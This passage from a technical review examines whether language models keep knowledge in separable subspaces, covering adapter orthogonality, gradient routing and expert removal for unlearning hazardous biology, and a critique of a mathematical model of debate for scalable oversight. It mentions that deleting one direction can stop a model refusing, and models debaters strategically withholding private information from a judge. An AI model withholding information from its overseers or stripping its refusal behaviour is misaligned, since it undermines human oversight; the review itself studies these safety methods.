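| Linear regression | 83.6% | −1.0% | 3.0% | 85.4% |

Editing random subspaces of the same size had an effect of only 2–3%. The edit to the other subspace was stronger than an ordinary deletion because it subtracted more than the whole component, reversing its sign. It still barely affected the common tasks, which is good evidence that the two methods are separable in these models.

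The evidence in pretrained models is weaker. Yan and colleagues tested twelve models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters on word tasks, such as giving antonyms or translating into French. In every model except Gemma-3-4B, the activations for unusual variants of these tasks were nearly orthogonal to the subspace of the familiar ones. But three familiar tasks span only a plane, so near-orthogonality would also be expected by chance. They describe this evidence as observational.

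### Months, weekdays and hours in the same subspace

Subjects that seem different can share a subspace when they require the same calculation. Feucht and colleagues compared their subspaces for months, weekdays, hours and ordinary addition in Llama-3.1-8B. At the last token of the prompt, the subspaces for the answer overlapped much more than 1,000 pairs of random subspaces, especially around layers 16 to 20. This baseline is lenient because activations are anisotropic, but interventions also support the overlap. Swaps from addition prompts, such as the one that turned 14 into February, gave the predicted answer at least 40% of the time for months, weekdays and hours.

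They also traced the calculation to individual neurons. In layer 18, 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the MLP, write strongly into the addition subspace. Zeroing them reduced addition accuracy from 95% to 24%, while zeroing all the other neurons in that MLP reduced it only to 86%. When they applied the same criterion to months, weekdays and hours, they found only one neuron outside the 28. Disabling these neurons to remove addition with months would probably damage addition with weekdays too.

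Within the shared subspace, there are nearly orthogonal directions for different parts of a number. Feucht and colleagues trained probes to recover

sin(2πn/T) and cos(2πn/T)

from the activation, where n is the sum and T is a period. The probes worked for periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. A period of 2 distinguishes odd from even, and a period of 10 identifies the last digit. The only pair of directions that wasn't nearly orthogonal was the sine and cosine for a period of 20, which had a cosine similarity of −0.21.

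These directions also affect the model's output. Disabling two neurons with a period of 2 moved probability from the correct month to its neighbours, which have the wrong parity. Probes trained only on addition could also steer answers about months, weekdays and hours, although the researchers had to amplify the signal tenfold. The near-right angles here separate the parts of a single calculation, not the subjects that use it.

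### Languages

It makes sense for a multilingual model to keep some information separate by language and share the rest. In 2022, Chang and colleagues found that some axes in XLM-R, a multilingual model, distinguished languages, while others were language-neutral and held information such as a token's position and part of speech. Shifting activations by the difference between two languages' averages was enough to make the model predict tokens in the other language. This result alone doesn't show that the shift leaves everything else intact.

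In *When Language Representations Interact*, Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026) studied the 28 possible pairs of four Germanic and four Romance languages in Qwen3-4B, Mistral-7B-v0.3 and Llama-3-8B. For each pair, they averaged the differences between the unembedding vectors of words and their translations to get a direction. They then measured the angles between these directions using the causal inner product.

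Pairs with no language in common were mostly near-orthogonal. Marinov and colleagues acknowledge that whitening can produce near-orthogonality in a high-dimensional space, so they put more weight on the exceptions. Overlaps were larger between linguistically similar languages, which random noise wouldn't explain. But translations in related languages often look alike, and the study used only words that are a single token in the model's vocabulary, so some of the pattern may come from spelling and vocabulary.

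Translation directions that share a language should overlap even in an ideal model. If English, French and German had orthogonal vectors of length 1, the directions from English to French and from English to German would each have length √2, and their dot product would be 1, so they would be 60° apart. A large angle between two languages' vectors is therefore a different finding from a large angle between two translation directions.

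The four Germanic languages formed the corners of a tetrahedron that was nearly orthogonal to the direction for the family as a whole. This adds little evidence of separability, since any four points that aren't in one plane form a tetrahedron, and made-up categories can show the same orthogonality to their parent. Adding language directions to the activations changed the log-odds of words but gave only limited control over the text that the models generated, so the study's evidence of separation is mainly geometric.

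### Safety behaviour

If safe behaviour had its own subspace, developers could protect that subspace while training a model further on other tasks. In 2025, Ponkshe and colleagues looked for such a subspace in the weights and activations of language models. They found none that selectively controlled safety. Subspaces that strengthened safe behaviour also strengthened unsafe behaviour, and prompts with different implications for safety produced overlapping activations.

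This is consistent with the difficulty Sharma and colleagues had in changing one kind of refusal alone. It doesn't contradict the finding that deleting one direction can make a model stop refusing, since such a deletion can affect other behaviour too. It also doesn't rule out a subspace that these methods missed, or a nonlinear separation. A defence that relies on freezing a "safety subspace" needs evidence that the subspace affects safety and little else.

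### Individual facts and subject domains

The best candidates for separate subspaces are properties that a model has to track at the same time. A word in the prompt has a position, a language and a preceding word, and the model may need all of them to predict what comes next. The model may also have to weigh a recalled fact against a statement in the prompt. Huang and Hahn's argument implies that features that occur together should become more orthogonal.

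A model may not need separate subspaces for different subject domains, because a passage is seldom about two unrelated subjects, such as virology and cookery. It could store both topics in overlapping directions of a single subspace. GPT-2 hints at this. Its topic subspace at layer 4 has only 32 dimensions, and the direction of the activation within it distinguished software licences, medical processes and online advertisements. However, recognising a topic requires much less than knowing the facts about it, so this result doesn't show where a model stores its knowledge of medicine.

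The experiment on Nobel laureates suggests something similar about facts. The laureates won prizes in different fields, but swapping a single subspace in Qwen made the model give the prompt's answer every time. At that layer, knowledge seems to be divided by the source of the answer, and facts about physicists and economists depend on the same subspace.

Facts about one entity may be even harder to separate. Huang and Hahn did not expect to find different subspaces for a city's country and its continent, because the country usually determines the continent. If a dataset divided its cities equally among six continents, the country would provide all log₂ 6 ≈ 2.6 bits of information about the continent. NDM might merge the two attributes because their mutual information is so high. Even if a model stored them in orthogonal subspaces, someone who deleted the continent could still work it out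 from the country.

None of the studies in this section measured principal angles between the subspaces for two individual facts, so they can't show how much such subspaces typically overlap. Comparing single facts is difficult because one fact provides little variation from which to estimate a subspace. Researchers can vary the wording of a question about Paris, but the estimated subspace may then represent the wording rather than the fact. If they use many capital cities instead, they estimate a subspace for the relation between countries and capitals.

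There is little evidence on whether knowledge of different subjects lies in separate subspaces. The closest result among these studies is that Park and colleagues' probes often worked poorly when transferred from one benchmark to another. They transferred better between tasks that needed similar skills. For instance, applying the subspaces from TruthfulQA to questions about age stereotypes increased agreement between knowledge and prediction by 5.72 percentage points. The researchers conclude that different tasks have geometrically distinct subspaces, but a probe can also fail to transfer because it has learned a peculiarity of its original benchmark.

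A direct study would apply the two-way test to subspaces for two domains, estimated from questions with the same format, language and difficulty. Without these controls, a subspace for virology might mostly represent technical vocabulary, and one for cookery might represent lists of instructions. If deleting them disrupted only these styles of writing, researchers could mistake the result for evidence that the two bodies of knowledge are separate.

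## Dividing knowledge between modules of one model

Ordinary training gives little assurance that a model will store virology and cooking in separate subspaces. An engineer may therefore prefer to put virology in a removable part of the model, such as a small add-on trained later or a block of neurons set aside from the start. Removing that part is simpler than erasure by projection because it doesn't require estimating a subspace. Whether this also removes the knowledge depends on what the part learned during training, which can't be determined from the angle between the parts.

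### What orthogonal adapters are

A weight matrix W turns an input x into an output Wx. A low-rank adapter, or LoRA, keeps W fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W_new = W + BA

The r rows of A are the directions the adapter reads from the input, and the r columns of B are the directions it writes to. The rank r is small compared with the dimensions of W.

Researchers mean several things by orthogonal adapters. The weakest condition treats each update BA as one long list of numbers and requires the dot product of the two lists to be zero. This dot product is

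⟨B₁A₁, B₂A₂⟩ = tr((B₁ᵀB₂)(A₂A₁ᵀ))

The dot product of two adapters' weight updates, B₁A₁ and B₂A₂, is zero if the adapters write to orthogonal subspaces (B₁ᵀB₂ = 0) or read from orthogonal subspaces (A₁A₂ᵀ = 0). Only the first condition guarantees that the vectors they add are orthogonal for every input x. For example, suppose one adapter adds the first entry of x to the first output, and another adds the second entry to the same output. They read orthogonal directions, so the dot product of their updates is zero, but for x = (1, 1) both add the same vector, (1, 0).

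The simplest way to merge two adapters is to add both updates to W, which gives the output

Wx + B₁A₁x + B₂A₂x

If x comes from a text that only the first adapter should handle, the last term is interference. It disappears if x is orthogonal to everything the second adapter reads. If only the subspaces the adapters write to are orthogonal, the interference remains, but in directions that the first adapter doesn't write to. Later layers can still mix the two adapters' outputs.

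### Less interference or different content

Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Decouple and Orthogonalize*, found that the merged model was more accurate when its adapters were more orthogonal. Their method, DO-Merging, merges the lengths and directions of the updates' columns separately, because adapters for different tasks vary greatly in size and the largest would otherwise dominate. It also slightly adjusts the A and B matrices by gradient descent to reduce the overlap between adapters, without using any data. These adjustments barely affected each adapter's accuracy on its own task.

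With eight image-classification adapters for a small vision transformer, DO-Merging averaged 77.9% accuracy, compared with 74.1% for simple addition and 76.2% for the best competing method. The eight adapters used separately averaged 88.1%, so merging lost about ten points. DO-Merging's gain over other methods also reflects its separate treatment of length and direction, so the rise in accuracy with orthogonality is more direct evidence that orthogonality helps.

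Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Inter-LoRA Orthogonality in Adapter Merging*, enforced exact orthogonality between adapters and found little benefit. They used 30 adapters for the image generator SDXL, each trained on one visual concept. Their method, orthogonal Monte Carlo dropout, lets at most one randomly chosen adapter contribute to each entry of a layer's output, so the dot product of any two adapters' contributions is zero for every input.

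The researchers merged all 435 pairs of adapters and asked five people which images better showed both concepts. The most informative comparison was with ordinary dropout, which blanks the same share of entries but lets the contributions overlap. The orthogonal version won 52.7% of these comparisons by majority vote. Simple addition beat the orthogonal version 81.3% of the time, probably because blanking half of each adapter's output reduced image quality.

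A single adapter still produced its concept when the researchers blanked 90% of its output entries, so the concept must be spread redundantly across them. Merging an adapter with a copy of itself in this way would give two exactly orthogonal contributions that hold the same concept, which helps explain why orthogonality made so little difference.

The two studies are compatible. Zheng and colleagues started with adapters for different tasks and measured how well the merged model performed each task. Orthogonality can help preserve that performance by reducing interference, but it doesn't make the adapters' content different if it wasn't already. The studies also used different kinds of model, and dropout has a drawback that DO-Merging avoids, so they didn't measure the same effect.

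### Task adapters and knowledge adapters

Some retrieval systems train an adapter for each document, find the documents relevant to a question, and merge their adapters instead of putting the text in the prompt. Each adapter learns from questions about its document, so it may learn a general way of answering questions as well as the facts. In *Decoupling Knowledge and Task Subspaces for Composable Parametric Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) suspected that repeating this general skill in every adapter makes merged adapters unstable. They trained one task adapter, froze it, and trained each document's knowledge adapter on top of it. The system then loads the task adapter once, however many documents it retrieves.

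They tried two ways of keeping the adapters apart. The soft constraint adds a penalty to the training loss,

λ‖A_T A_Kᵀ‖²

where A_T and A_K contain the directions that the task and knowledge adapters read, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The hard constraint sets

A_K = Â V_⊥ᵀ

where the columns of V_⊥ span all the directions orthogonal to the rows of A_T. Training changes only Â, so the overlap is always exactly zero.

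On three Llama models, scores were often steadier with either constraint as the number of retrieved documents rose from one to ten. The pattern varied between datasets, and putting the documents in the prompt remained competitive in some cases. The comparison with ordinary document adapters also makes two changes at once, adding a separate task adapter and the orthogonality constraint.

With the soft constraint, cosines between knowledge adapters tended to be higher for related passages than for unrelated ones, but with the hard constraint they were near zero for both. Su and colleagues attribute the near-zero cosines to how they built the hard version and warn against using them to judge whether documents are related.

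### What document adapters store

Pulici, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Mostly Reading*, measured both the angles between document adapters and what the adapters had learned. They trained a rank-8 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each of 150 Wikipedia articles. Across all 11,175 pairs, the mean cosine between the adapters' updates was 0.0066, an angle of 89.6°. No pair had a cosine above 0.013.

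This doesn't show that the adapters hold different knowledge, because two adapters that received identical training signals would be even closer to orthogonal. Each adapter's A starts from different random numbers. Suppose both adapters receive the same gradient G for the full weight matrix, and their A matrices stay near their starting values. Under plain gradient descent, each B becomes proportional to GAᵀ, so the update is proportional to

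GAᵀA ≈ GP

up to a scale factor, where P is the projection onto the r random directions that A reads. Both adapters learn the same correction, but each applies it only to its own small, random part of the input space. If the input has d_in entries, the expected cosine between the updates is about

(r/d_in)²‖G‖² / ((r/d_in)‖G‖²) = r/d_in

For r = 8 and d_in = 4096, this is 0.002. The average over all the matrices that Pulici and colleagues adapted is 0.0018, which corresponds to an angle of about 89.9°.

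The measured mean is nearly four times this value, which indicates that the adapters had moved towards shared input directions. The subspaces they write to also overlap more than random subspaces do, with the square root of the overlap score averaging 0.155 compared with 0.051. The adapters are therefore nearly orthogonal, but clearly more aligned than random ones.

The researchers used two tests to find out what the adapters had stored. In the first, the model answered questions with the article in the prompt. In the second, it filled in facts missing from sentences without seeing the article, so it had to rely on its weights. In the table, 100% is the improvement over the base model from using the article's own adapter.

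| Adapter in use | Article in the prompt | Missing fact, no article |
|---|---|---|
| Random adapter from another article | 82% | 2% |
| Merge of 16 or more articles' adapters | 87–89% | 12–16% |
| One adapter trained on all the articles together | 99% | 94% |

When the article is in the prompt, an adapter mostly adds a general ability to extract answers from text in this format. Adapters trained on the questions without the article scored almost as well on this test as those trained with it (0.773 against 0.822). When the article was not in the prompt, the adapters trained without it recalled fewer facts than the unmodified model. These results support Su and colleagues' suspicion that document adapters share a large task component.

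The adapters did store some content. An article's own adapter raised recall of its missing facts by 0.094 on a scale from 0 to 1. The small differences in angle were related to domain, such as law or medicine, since 71% of an adapter's six nearest neighbours came from the same domain, compared with 16% by chance. When the researchers combined one article's text with another's questions, the angles reflected the text rather than the questions.

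Although the adapters were nearly orthogonal, adding them together lost most of this content. The merges kept 12–16% of the gain in recall, but the intervals for these figures all include zero, so they may have kept none. A single adapter of the same rank kept 94% when trained on all the articles together, so limited capacity doesn't explain the loss. Merging gives each of N adapters a weight of 1/N, which may weaken its facts, although a tuned weight did no better. The evidence comes from three facts per article and one model, which had probably seen the articles before.

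The angle expected by chance also matters when interpreting larger subspaces. *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (Prasanth K, 2026) compared the features that an adapter adds to Gemma-2-9B with the base model's own. The mean principal angle between their 256-dimensional subspaces was 73.7°, while two random subspaces of this size in 3,584 dimensions have a mean angle of about 77°. The adapter's features are therefore slightly closer to the base model's than chance would predict, although the paper takes the angle as evidence of substantial separation. Its better evidence of a difference is that dictionaries trained on the adapter's changes reconstruct them much more accurately than the base model's dictionaries do.

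### Gradient routing

Two separate blocks of neurons span orthogonal subspaces even before training. For the blocks to learn different things, training has to control which data changes which block. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler et al., 2024) does this by masking gradients, the signals that determine how training adjusts each weight. The network processes every example normally, but the mask blocks part of the update, so each example changes only the block chosen for it.

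They demonstrated this on a network that compresses pictures of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and reconstructs them. They routed digits 0–4 to one half of the 32 numbers and digits 5–9 to the other, and added a penalty that discouraged unnecessary activity. A new decoder that saw only the second half could reconstruct digits 5–9 but produced almost the same image for every picture of 0–4. Training on different digits would not have been enough to achieve this, because networks trained on only one group still produced encodings from which a decoder could reconstruct the other.

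Cloud and colleagues added extra neurons to a language model, routed the unwanted text to them during training, and then deleted them. Brief training on ordinary text repaired some of the damage from the deletion. They tested this on a small model trained on children's stories, to remove its knowledge of stories about forests and trees. When only some of those stories were labelled, deleting the neurons removed more of this knowledge than retraining the model without the labelled stories did.

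The likely explanation is an effect that Cloud and colleagues call absorption. The labelled stories create useful features in the extra neurons, and unlabelled stories use the same features, so training puts less pressure on the rest of the network to learn them. Absorption also appeared in a larger model in which the researchers routed only the word "California" to one coordinate of the residual stream. The output directions for "Oregon" and "Texas" became aligned with that coordinate too.

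The method made the story model worse at other stories, and the more data the researchers routed, the worse it became. They also retrained the models on 64 forest stories to see how easily the knowledge returned. When every forest story was labelled, filtering the data made the knowledge hardest to restore. After the researchers corrected for the routed model's general loss of ability, its forest knowledge was about as hard to restore as that of a model treated with RMU, which fine-tunes a finished model to scramble its internal representations of unwanted text.

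The researchers also tried to remove knowledge of virology from a model with 0.7 billion parameters, by routing 20 related words to 80 neurons in each of eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the prediction loss by 1.69 on virology texts and by 1.94 on ordinary text, so the immediate effect was not selective. They then repaired the model with 32 steps of ordinary training and retrained it on two virology texts. Afterward, the loss was still 0.18 above its original level on virology texts, compared with 0.03 on ordinary text. This is evidence of a selective effect, but the model had recovered most of its ability to predict virology texts.

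### Selective gradient masking

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, improved on this method with selective gradient masking. They reserve one attention head and 64 MLP neurons in every layer for the knowledge they want to remove, and treat three kinds of training text differently:

- Text labelled as unwanted can change only the reserved weights.
- Text known to be harmless passes through the model with the reserved weights set to zero, so the rest of the model learns to work without them.
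- Text with an uncertain label trains the whole model normally.

Shilov and colleagues mask the gradients of the weights during training, then permanently set the reserved weights to zero. Cloud and colleagues had masked the gradients of activations, which also disrupts updates to earlier layers and lets some unwanted text change the other weights.

They trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and removed its knowledge of biology, which made up 3.7% of the text. For any given loss on general topics, the model predicted biology text less well than models trained on filtered data, even when the filter also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. The method needed about 5–6% more computing to reach the same general performance.

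To test relearning, Shilov and colleagues fine-tuned each model on an equal mixture of biology and other text until it predicted biology as well as an unfiltered model. The model treated with RMU needed 50 steps, while the one with selective gradient masking needed 350, the same as the strictly filtered model. Removing the reserved weights was therefore about as durable as never training on those articles.

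They also measured how much knowledge from unlabelled text leaks into the rest of the model. In a bilingual model from which they removed Spanish, 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens left behind about as much knowledge as ordinary training on 965,000 tokens would, which is 0.7% as many. Leakage decreased as models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters. All these models are tiny by current standards, and prediction loss is only a proxy for whether a model can help someone carry out a dangerous task.

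### Moving knowledge after training

These methods require training a model from scratch. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) instead tried to move hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge that existing models had learned. They used mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small networks called experts and a router sends each token to a few of them.

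Their method, REX, copies the eight experts in each layer that hazardous text activates most relative to ordinary text. The researchers then train only the copies on hazardous text. On ordinary text, they switch the copies off and train only the original experts. The router learns to send each kind of text to the intended experts. After removing the copies, the researchers apply a light version of RMU to clean up hazardous knowledge that remains in the rest of the model.

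The table shows the accuracy of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on questions about hazardous biology, where guessing would score 25%, and on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge.

| Version | Hazardous biology | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.2% | 82.4% |
| After cleanup, copied experts attached | 80.8% | 80.1% |
| After cleanup, copied experts removed | 32.4% | 77.2% |
| After further training, experts attached | 81.7% | 80.7% |
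| After further training, experts removed | 42.8% | 78.7% |

The second and third versions differ only in the copied experts, and restoring those experts brings back nearly all of the model's ability to answer biology questions. This is strong evidence that the experts hold something essential to the answers.

In another model, Intern-S2, removing the copied experts before the cleanup lowered the biology score only from 79.4% to 64.3%. Removing the same number of randomly chosen original experts left it at 78.9%, so the larger drop was specific to the copies, but much of the knowledge was still in other weights. Bringing the score down to 29.6% required the cleanup.

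Most of the fall in MMLU scores was in subjects close to the target. In the biology experiments, ten biology and health subjects accounted for 57–75% of the total fall, although they make up 15% of MMLU.

Jin and colleagues report that REX resists relearning better than other methods. The same further training on 250 million tokens of general instructions raised the biology score of the RMU version of Qwen3.5 from 44.1% to 78.3%, and that of the REX version from 32.4% to 42.8%. However, the REX model had its copied experts attached during this training, and the researchers removed them afterwards. The experts may have absorbed biology-related changes, so removing them may have also removed those changes. The public version doesn't include these experts, so the comparison doesn't show how quickly someone who downloads it could restore the knowledge.

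### Experts trained by different owners

In *FlexOlmo*, Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) keep each data owner's training data separate. They start with a model trained on public text and give each owner a copy. The owner freezes the copy, adds one new expert per layer, and trains only that expert and the vector that determines when the router selects it. The owners then contribute their experts to a shared model without revealing their data. The experts can work together without joint training because each was trained alongside the same frozen public model.

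Deleting an owner's experts and routing vectors removes the influence of that owner's data. If nobody has retrained the router after merging, the remaining weights are exactly those the model would have had without that owner. This is a stronger guarantee than a low test score. It also means that relearning the subject should be no easier than teaching it to a model that never used the data.

The guarantee covers a dataset rather than a whole subject, so if a hospital withdraws its virology records, the model may still know virology from public text or another owner's papers. Cloud and colleagues saw a similar problem in an older design with separate experts for wanted and unwanted stories. Unless all the unwanted stories were labelled, some of them trained the expert that was kept, so deleting the other one did not remove the knowledge.

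Adding experts for seven kinds of data, such as news, code and mathematics, gave an average relative improvement of 41% over the public model across 31 tasks. Combining experts sometimes helped on tasks where no single dataset had helped. If an owner leaves, the combined model could therefore also get worse at tasks outside that owner's subject, even though the public model stays intact.

### Checking that a module is removable

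As in the two-way test for subspaces, researchers should score the model with and without the module, and compare the difference with the effect of removing a random module of the same size. For a document adapter, the equivalent control is an adapter trained on another document. The test questions should omit the source text and use a format the module wasn't trained on, or a general skill can look like stored knowledge.

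Side effects are best measured separately for each subject, because a broad average can hide severe damage to a neighbouring subject such as immunology.

To test for relearning, researchers should start with the exact model the recipient will get, with the module removed. They should try ordinary fine-tuning and deliberate training on the missing subject, and compare how much text this takes with how much it takes for a model that never saw the subject. A model that passes can still use virology that someone pastes into the prompt, as Shilov and colleagues expect of theirs.

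A module that can be removed from one model, such as one that holds its knowledge of virology, won't necessarily work in another. An adapter is a correction to one particular set of weights, and an expert takes as input the activations of the model it was trained with.

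## A mathematical model of two systems with different knowledge

Two models can also combine their knowledge by exchanging text instead of weights. For example, they can debate each other before a judge. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a method of scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems on tasks too hard for people to evaluate directly. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) needs only one model, which judges its own answers against a written set of principles, or constitution, and learns to give better ones.

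*Knowledge Divergence and the Value of Debate for Scalable Oversight* (Young, 2026) analyzes mathematically when a debate between two models can beat RLAIF with either of them. The answer is based on the principal angles between the models' subspaces. The paper reports no experiments.

### Scores as projections

Suppose a map h turns every possible output y into a vector of d numbers. Models A and B have k-dimensional subspaces V_A and V_B, which contain the outputs each can represent. A vector w of length 1, the preference direction, stands for the constitution, and the score of an output is

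K(y) = w·h(y)

Young takes the best score of each model to be the length of w's projection onto its subspace:

K_A = ‖P_A w‖ and K_B = ‖P_B w‖

This is the highest score of any unit vector in the subspace, because w·a = (P_A w)·a for every a in V_A, which is largest when a points along P_A w. The formula therefore assumes that outputs have length 1 and that one of them points in exactly this direction. Without a limit on length, a model could raise its score by lengthening its vector.

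For the debate, Young projects w onto the sum V_A + V_B, which contains every vector made by adding a vector from V_A to one from V_B. The joint score is K_AB = ‖P_{A+B} w‖, and the gain from debate is

gain = K_AB − max(K_A, K_B)

Young explains the joint score by saying that debate can access any output in either model's subspace, but the sum of the two subspaces usually contains far more than that. For example, two different lines through the origin add up to a plane. If the debate had to end with an output from one of the two subspaces, the joint score would equal the better single score, so the gain would always be zero. The gain comes entirely from combining the models' outputs into something neither could produce alone.

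### Deriving the gain

Let A be the model with the higher score, and write K for that score. Let u_i and v_i be the principal vectors of V_A and V_B, separated by the angle θ_i. For every angle above zero, subtract from v_i the part that lies in V_A and scale the rest to length 1:

p_i = (v_i − cos θ_i · u_i) / sin θ_i

These are B's private directions. They are orthogonal to V_A and to one another, so together with the u_i they form an orthonormal basis of V_A + V_B. The squared length of w's projection onto the sum is therefore

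K_AB² = Σ(w·u_i)² + Σ(w·p_i)² = K² + η²

Here η is what Young calls private information, the length of the part of w that B's private directions capture. Taking the square root and subtracting K gives

gain = √(K² + η²) − K

If η is much smaller than K, the gain is approximately η²/(2K). With K = 0.7 and η = 0.1, it is 0.007. If η is much larger than K, the gain is close to η. With K = 0.1 and η = 0.9, it is 0.81. The formula is smooth and has no threshold between these two regimes, although Young calls the change a phase transition.

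If the subspaces are identical, there are no private directions, so η is zero and debate offers no advantage over RLAIF. Young presents this as the case of two models trained on the same data, and connects it with evidence that the errors of capable models are becoming more alike. But models trained on the same data can still have different subspaces, since Young also lists randomness in training as a source of nonzero angles. Two models can also share a subspace and know different things. For example, they could represent capital cities in the same plane even if one has learned that Australia's capital is Canberra and the other that it is Sydney. A debate between them might be useful, although the formula gives debate no advantage in this case.

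### An example in three dimensions

In Young's example, the coordinate directions e₁ and e₂ span V_A, e₁ and e₃ span V_B, and w = (e₂ + e₃)/√2. We can think of e₁ as general knowledge that both models have, e₂ as virology, e₃ as cookery, and w as the preferences of someone with a question about food poisoning.

The principal angles are 0° and 90°. The projection of w onto V_A is (0, 0.707, 0), so A scores 0.707 alone, and B scores the same. Their subspaces add up to the whole space, which contains w, so the joint score is 1. B's only private direction is e₃, which gives η = 0.707 and

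gain = √(0.5 + 0.5) − 0.707 = 0.293

Young uses this example to show how competition could force a model to reveal information that only it has. Each model argues for its own private direction because it would lose to the other's argument if it withheld that direction. But neither model could reveal the best output, w, because w lies in neither subspace. If w lay in one model's subspace, that model would already score 1 on its own and the gain would be zero.

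The gain therefore does not account for one of the main reasons for holding a debate. Someone who doesn't know which of two models is right may find out from their arguments, even if the better model already had the complete answer.

### Larger angles can mean smaller gains

The calculations in this section are original to this report and test Young's claim that debate becomes more valuable as the angles between two models grow.

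For orthogonal subspaces, B's private directions are simply its principal vectors, so η = K_B. Since K_B is at most K,

gain = √(K² + K_B²) − K ≤ (√2 − 1)K ≈ 0.41K

Completely different subspaces can thus raise the better model's score by at most 41%, as in the three-dimensional example. Young considers debate essential when η is much larger than K, but this can't happen at 90°.

Young's claim rests on a special case in which all the principal angles equal θ and w has the same dot product, α, with every principal vector. Each private direction then contributes

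w·p_i = α(1 − cos θ)/sin θ = α tan(θ/2)

so η = α√k · tan(θ/2). Young concludes that the gain grows without bound as θ approaches 90°. However, tan(θ/2) is the tangent of half the angle, which reaches only 1 at 90°. Model A's own score in this case is K = α√k, so

η = K tan(θ/2) ≤ K

and the gain again stops at 0.41K. No gain could exceed 1 in any case, because w has length 1.

The special case also depends on the signs of the dot products. If w has a dot product of α with each u_i and −α with each v_i, the same calculation gives η = K/tan(θ/2), which increases as the angle decreases. The table shows how much the signs affect the result for two models whose subspaces are lines. In every case w lies in the plane of the lines, so the joint score is 1.

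| Angle between the lines | Gain if w bisects the narrow angle | Gain if w is perpendicular to one line | Gain if w bisects the wide angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5° | 0.001 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| 30° | 0.03 | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| 60° | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.50 |
| 90° | 0.29 | 0 | 0.29 |

At 5°, the gain can be close to 0 or close to 1, depending on w. When w is perpendicular to one line, increasing the angle to 90° reduces the gain from 0.91 to zero, because the other line then points along w and its model gains nothing from debate. The last column gives the largest possible gain for each angle, 1 − sin(θ/2), which falls as θ grows. The same limit holds for larger subspaces if θ is their smallest principal angle above 0°.

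The large gains at small angles come from an unrealistic kind of cooperation. Let a and b be unit vectors along two lines 5° apart, with w perpendicular to a. The model with line a scores zero and the other scores sin 5° = 0.087. To produce w, they have to compute

w = 11.47b − 11.43a

These two contributions nearly cancel, so a 1% error in either shifts the result by about 0.11. Linear readouts at small angles amplify noise in the same way. The gain of 0.91 depends on recombining the vectors without noise. It is also unclear what subtracting 11 times one model's argument from the other's would mean in a debate.

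Angles alone therefore don't determine the gain. An estimate also needs w, and a noise level if the angles are small.

### Adding more debaters

The formula extends to several models. If η_j is the private information that model j adds to what the earlier ones have, the joint score is

√(K₁² + η₂² + … + η_n²)

Suppose the models' subspaces are all orthogonal and each model scores 0.4 alone. Two of them score 0.57 together, three score 0.69 and four score 0.80, so the second, third and fourth models add 0.17, 0.13 and 0.11. Young proposes to stop adding models when the gain from the next one is less than the cost of adding it.

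Young also claims that gains always shrink in this way if one adds the most informative remaining model at each step. The proof covers models with equal private information, but the private information can also grow. Take w = (0, 0.995, 0.1) and three models with one line each, along (0, 0, 1), (cos 5°, sin 5°, 0) and (1, 0, 0). The rule adds them in this order. By this reference's calculation, the first scores 0.1, the second adds 0.03 and the third adds 0.87. The third model would score zero alone, but its line and the second model's line together span the direction (0, 1, 0), which contains most of w.

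### When the models compete

A debater may have an incentive to win as well as to produce a good final answer. Young represents this with a game in which each model either contributes its private information for the other to build on or plays strategically by promoting its own position. The score is R if both contribute, P if both play strategically and S if only one contributes, with R > P > S. Each model's payoff is this score, plus a bonus λ if it plays strategically.

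The table uses R = 1, P = 0.7 and S = 0.2.

| A's action | B's action | Score | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contributes | Contributes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Contributes | Strategic | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 + λ |
| Strategic | Contributes | 0.2 | 0.2 + λ | 0.2 |
| Strategic | Strategic | 0.7 | 0.7 + λ | 0.7 + λ |

A moves first, and B sees A's choice before making its own. If A plays strategically, B does too, because 0.7 + λ is more than 0.2. If A contributes, B does so as long as 1 is more than 0.2 + λ, which is true for any bonus below R − S = 0.8. A can work this out in advance, so with a bonus below 0.8 it is really choosing between 1 and 0.7 + λ. It contributes only if

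λ < R − P = 0.3

With a bonus of 0.2, both models contribute and the score is 1. With a bonus of 0.4, both play strategically and the score is 0.7, even though B would have contributed if A had.

Young equates P with the best score the models can reach without coordinating, so the threshold equals the gain from debate. A large gain can therefore persist under strong competition, while a gain of 0.007 disappears once the bonus exceeds 0.007. Young concludes that combining knowledge may require cooperation, or weaker competition than debate normally involves.

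The result depends on the rules of the game. If the models chose at the same time, it would still be an equilibrium for both to contribute with bonuses up to 0.8, but it would also be an equilibrium for both to play strategically. Both models also get the bonus if they both play strategically, unlike in a debate where only one can win. The proof doesn't use the angles and works for any numbers with R > P > S. The game shows that competition can prevent two models from combining their knowledge, but it can't be used to predict how strong the competition would have to be in a real debate.

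### Withholding information over several rounds

Young next lets the models learn from each other. In each round, B gives A a unit vector d that is new to A, and A adds it to its subspace. This reduces η² by (w·d)². The joint score stays the same because d was already in the sum of the two subspaces, so A's score gradually catches up with the joint score.

Let m be the number of principal angles above zero, which is also the number of B's private directions. Young claims that if B always reveals the most useful direction, A reaches the joint score within m rounds and may need all m. For example, suppose B has four private directions, each with a dot product of 0.3 with w. If B reveals them one at a time, η² falls from 0.36 to 0.27, 0.18, 0.09 and 0.

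Young's definition, however, also lets B reveal the sum of these four directions, scaled to length 1. This vector has a dot product of 4 × 0.3/2 = 0.6 with w, so revealing it removes all of η² in the first round. By this reference's calculation, one round is always enough under the definition, so the count of m rounds requires an extra rule that B can reveal only one separate item at a time.

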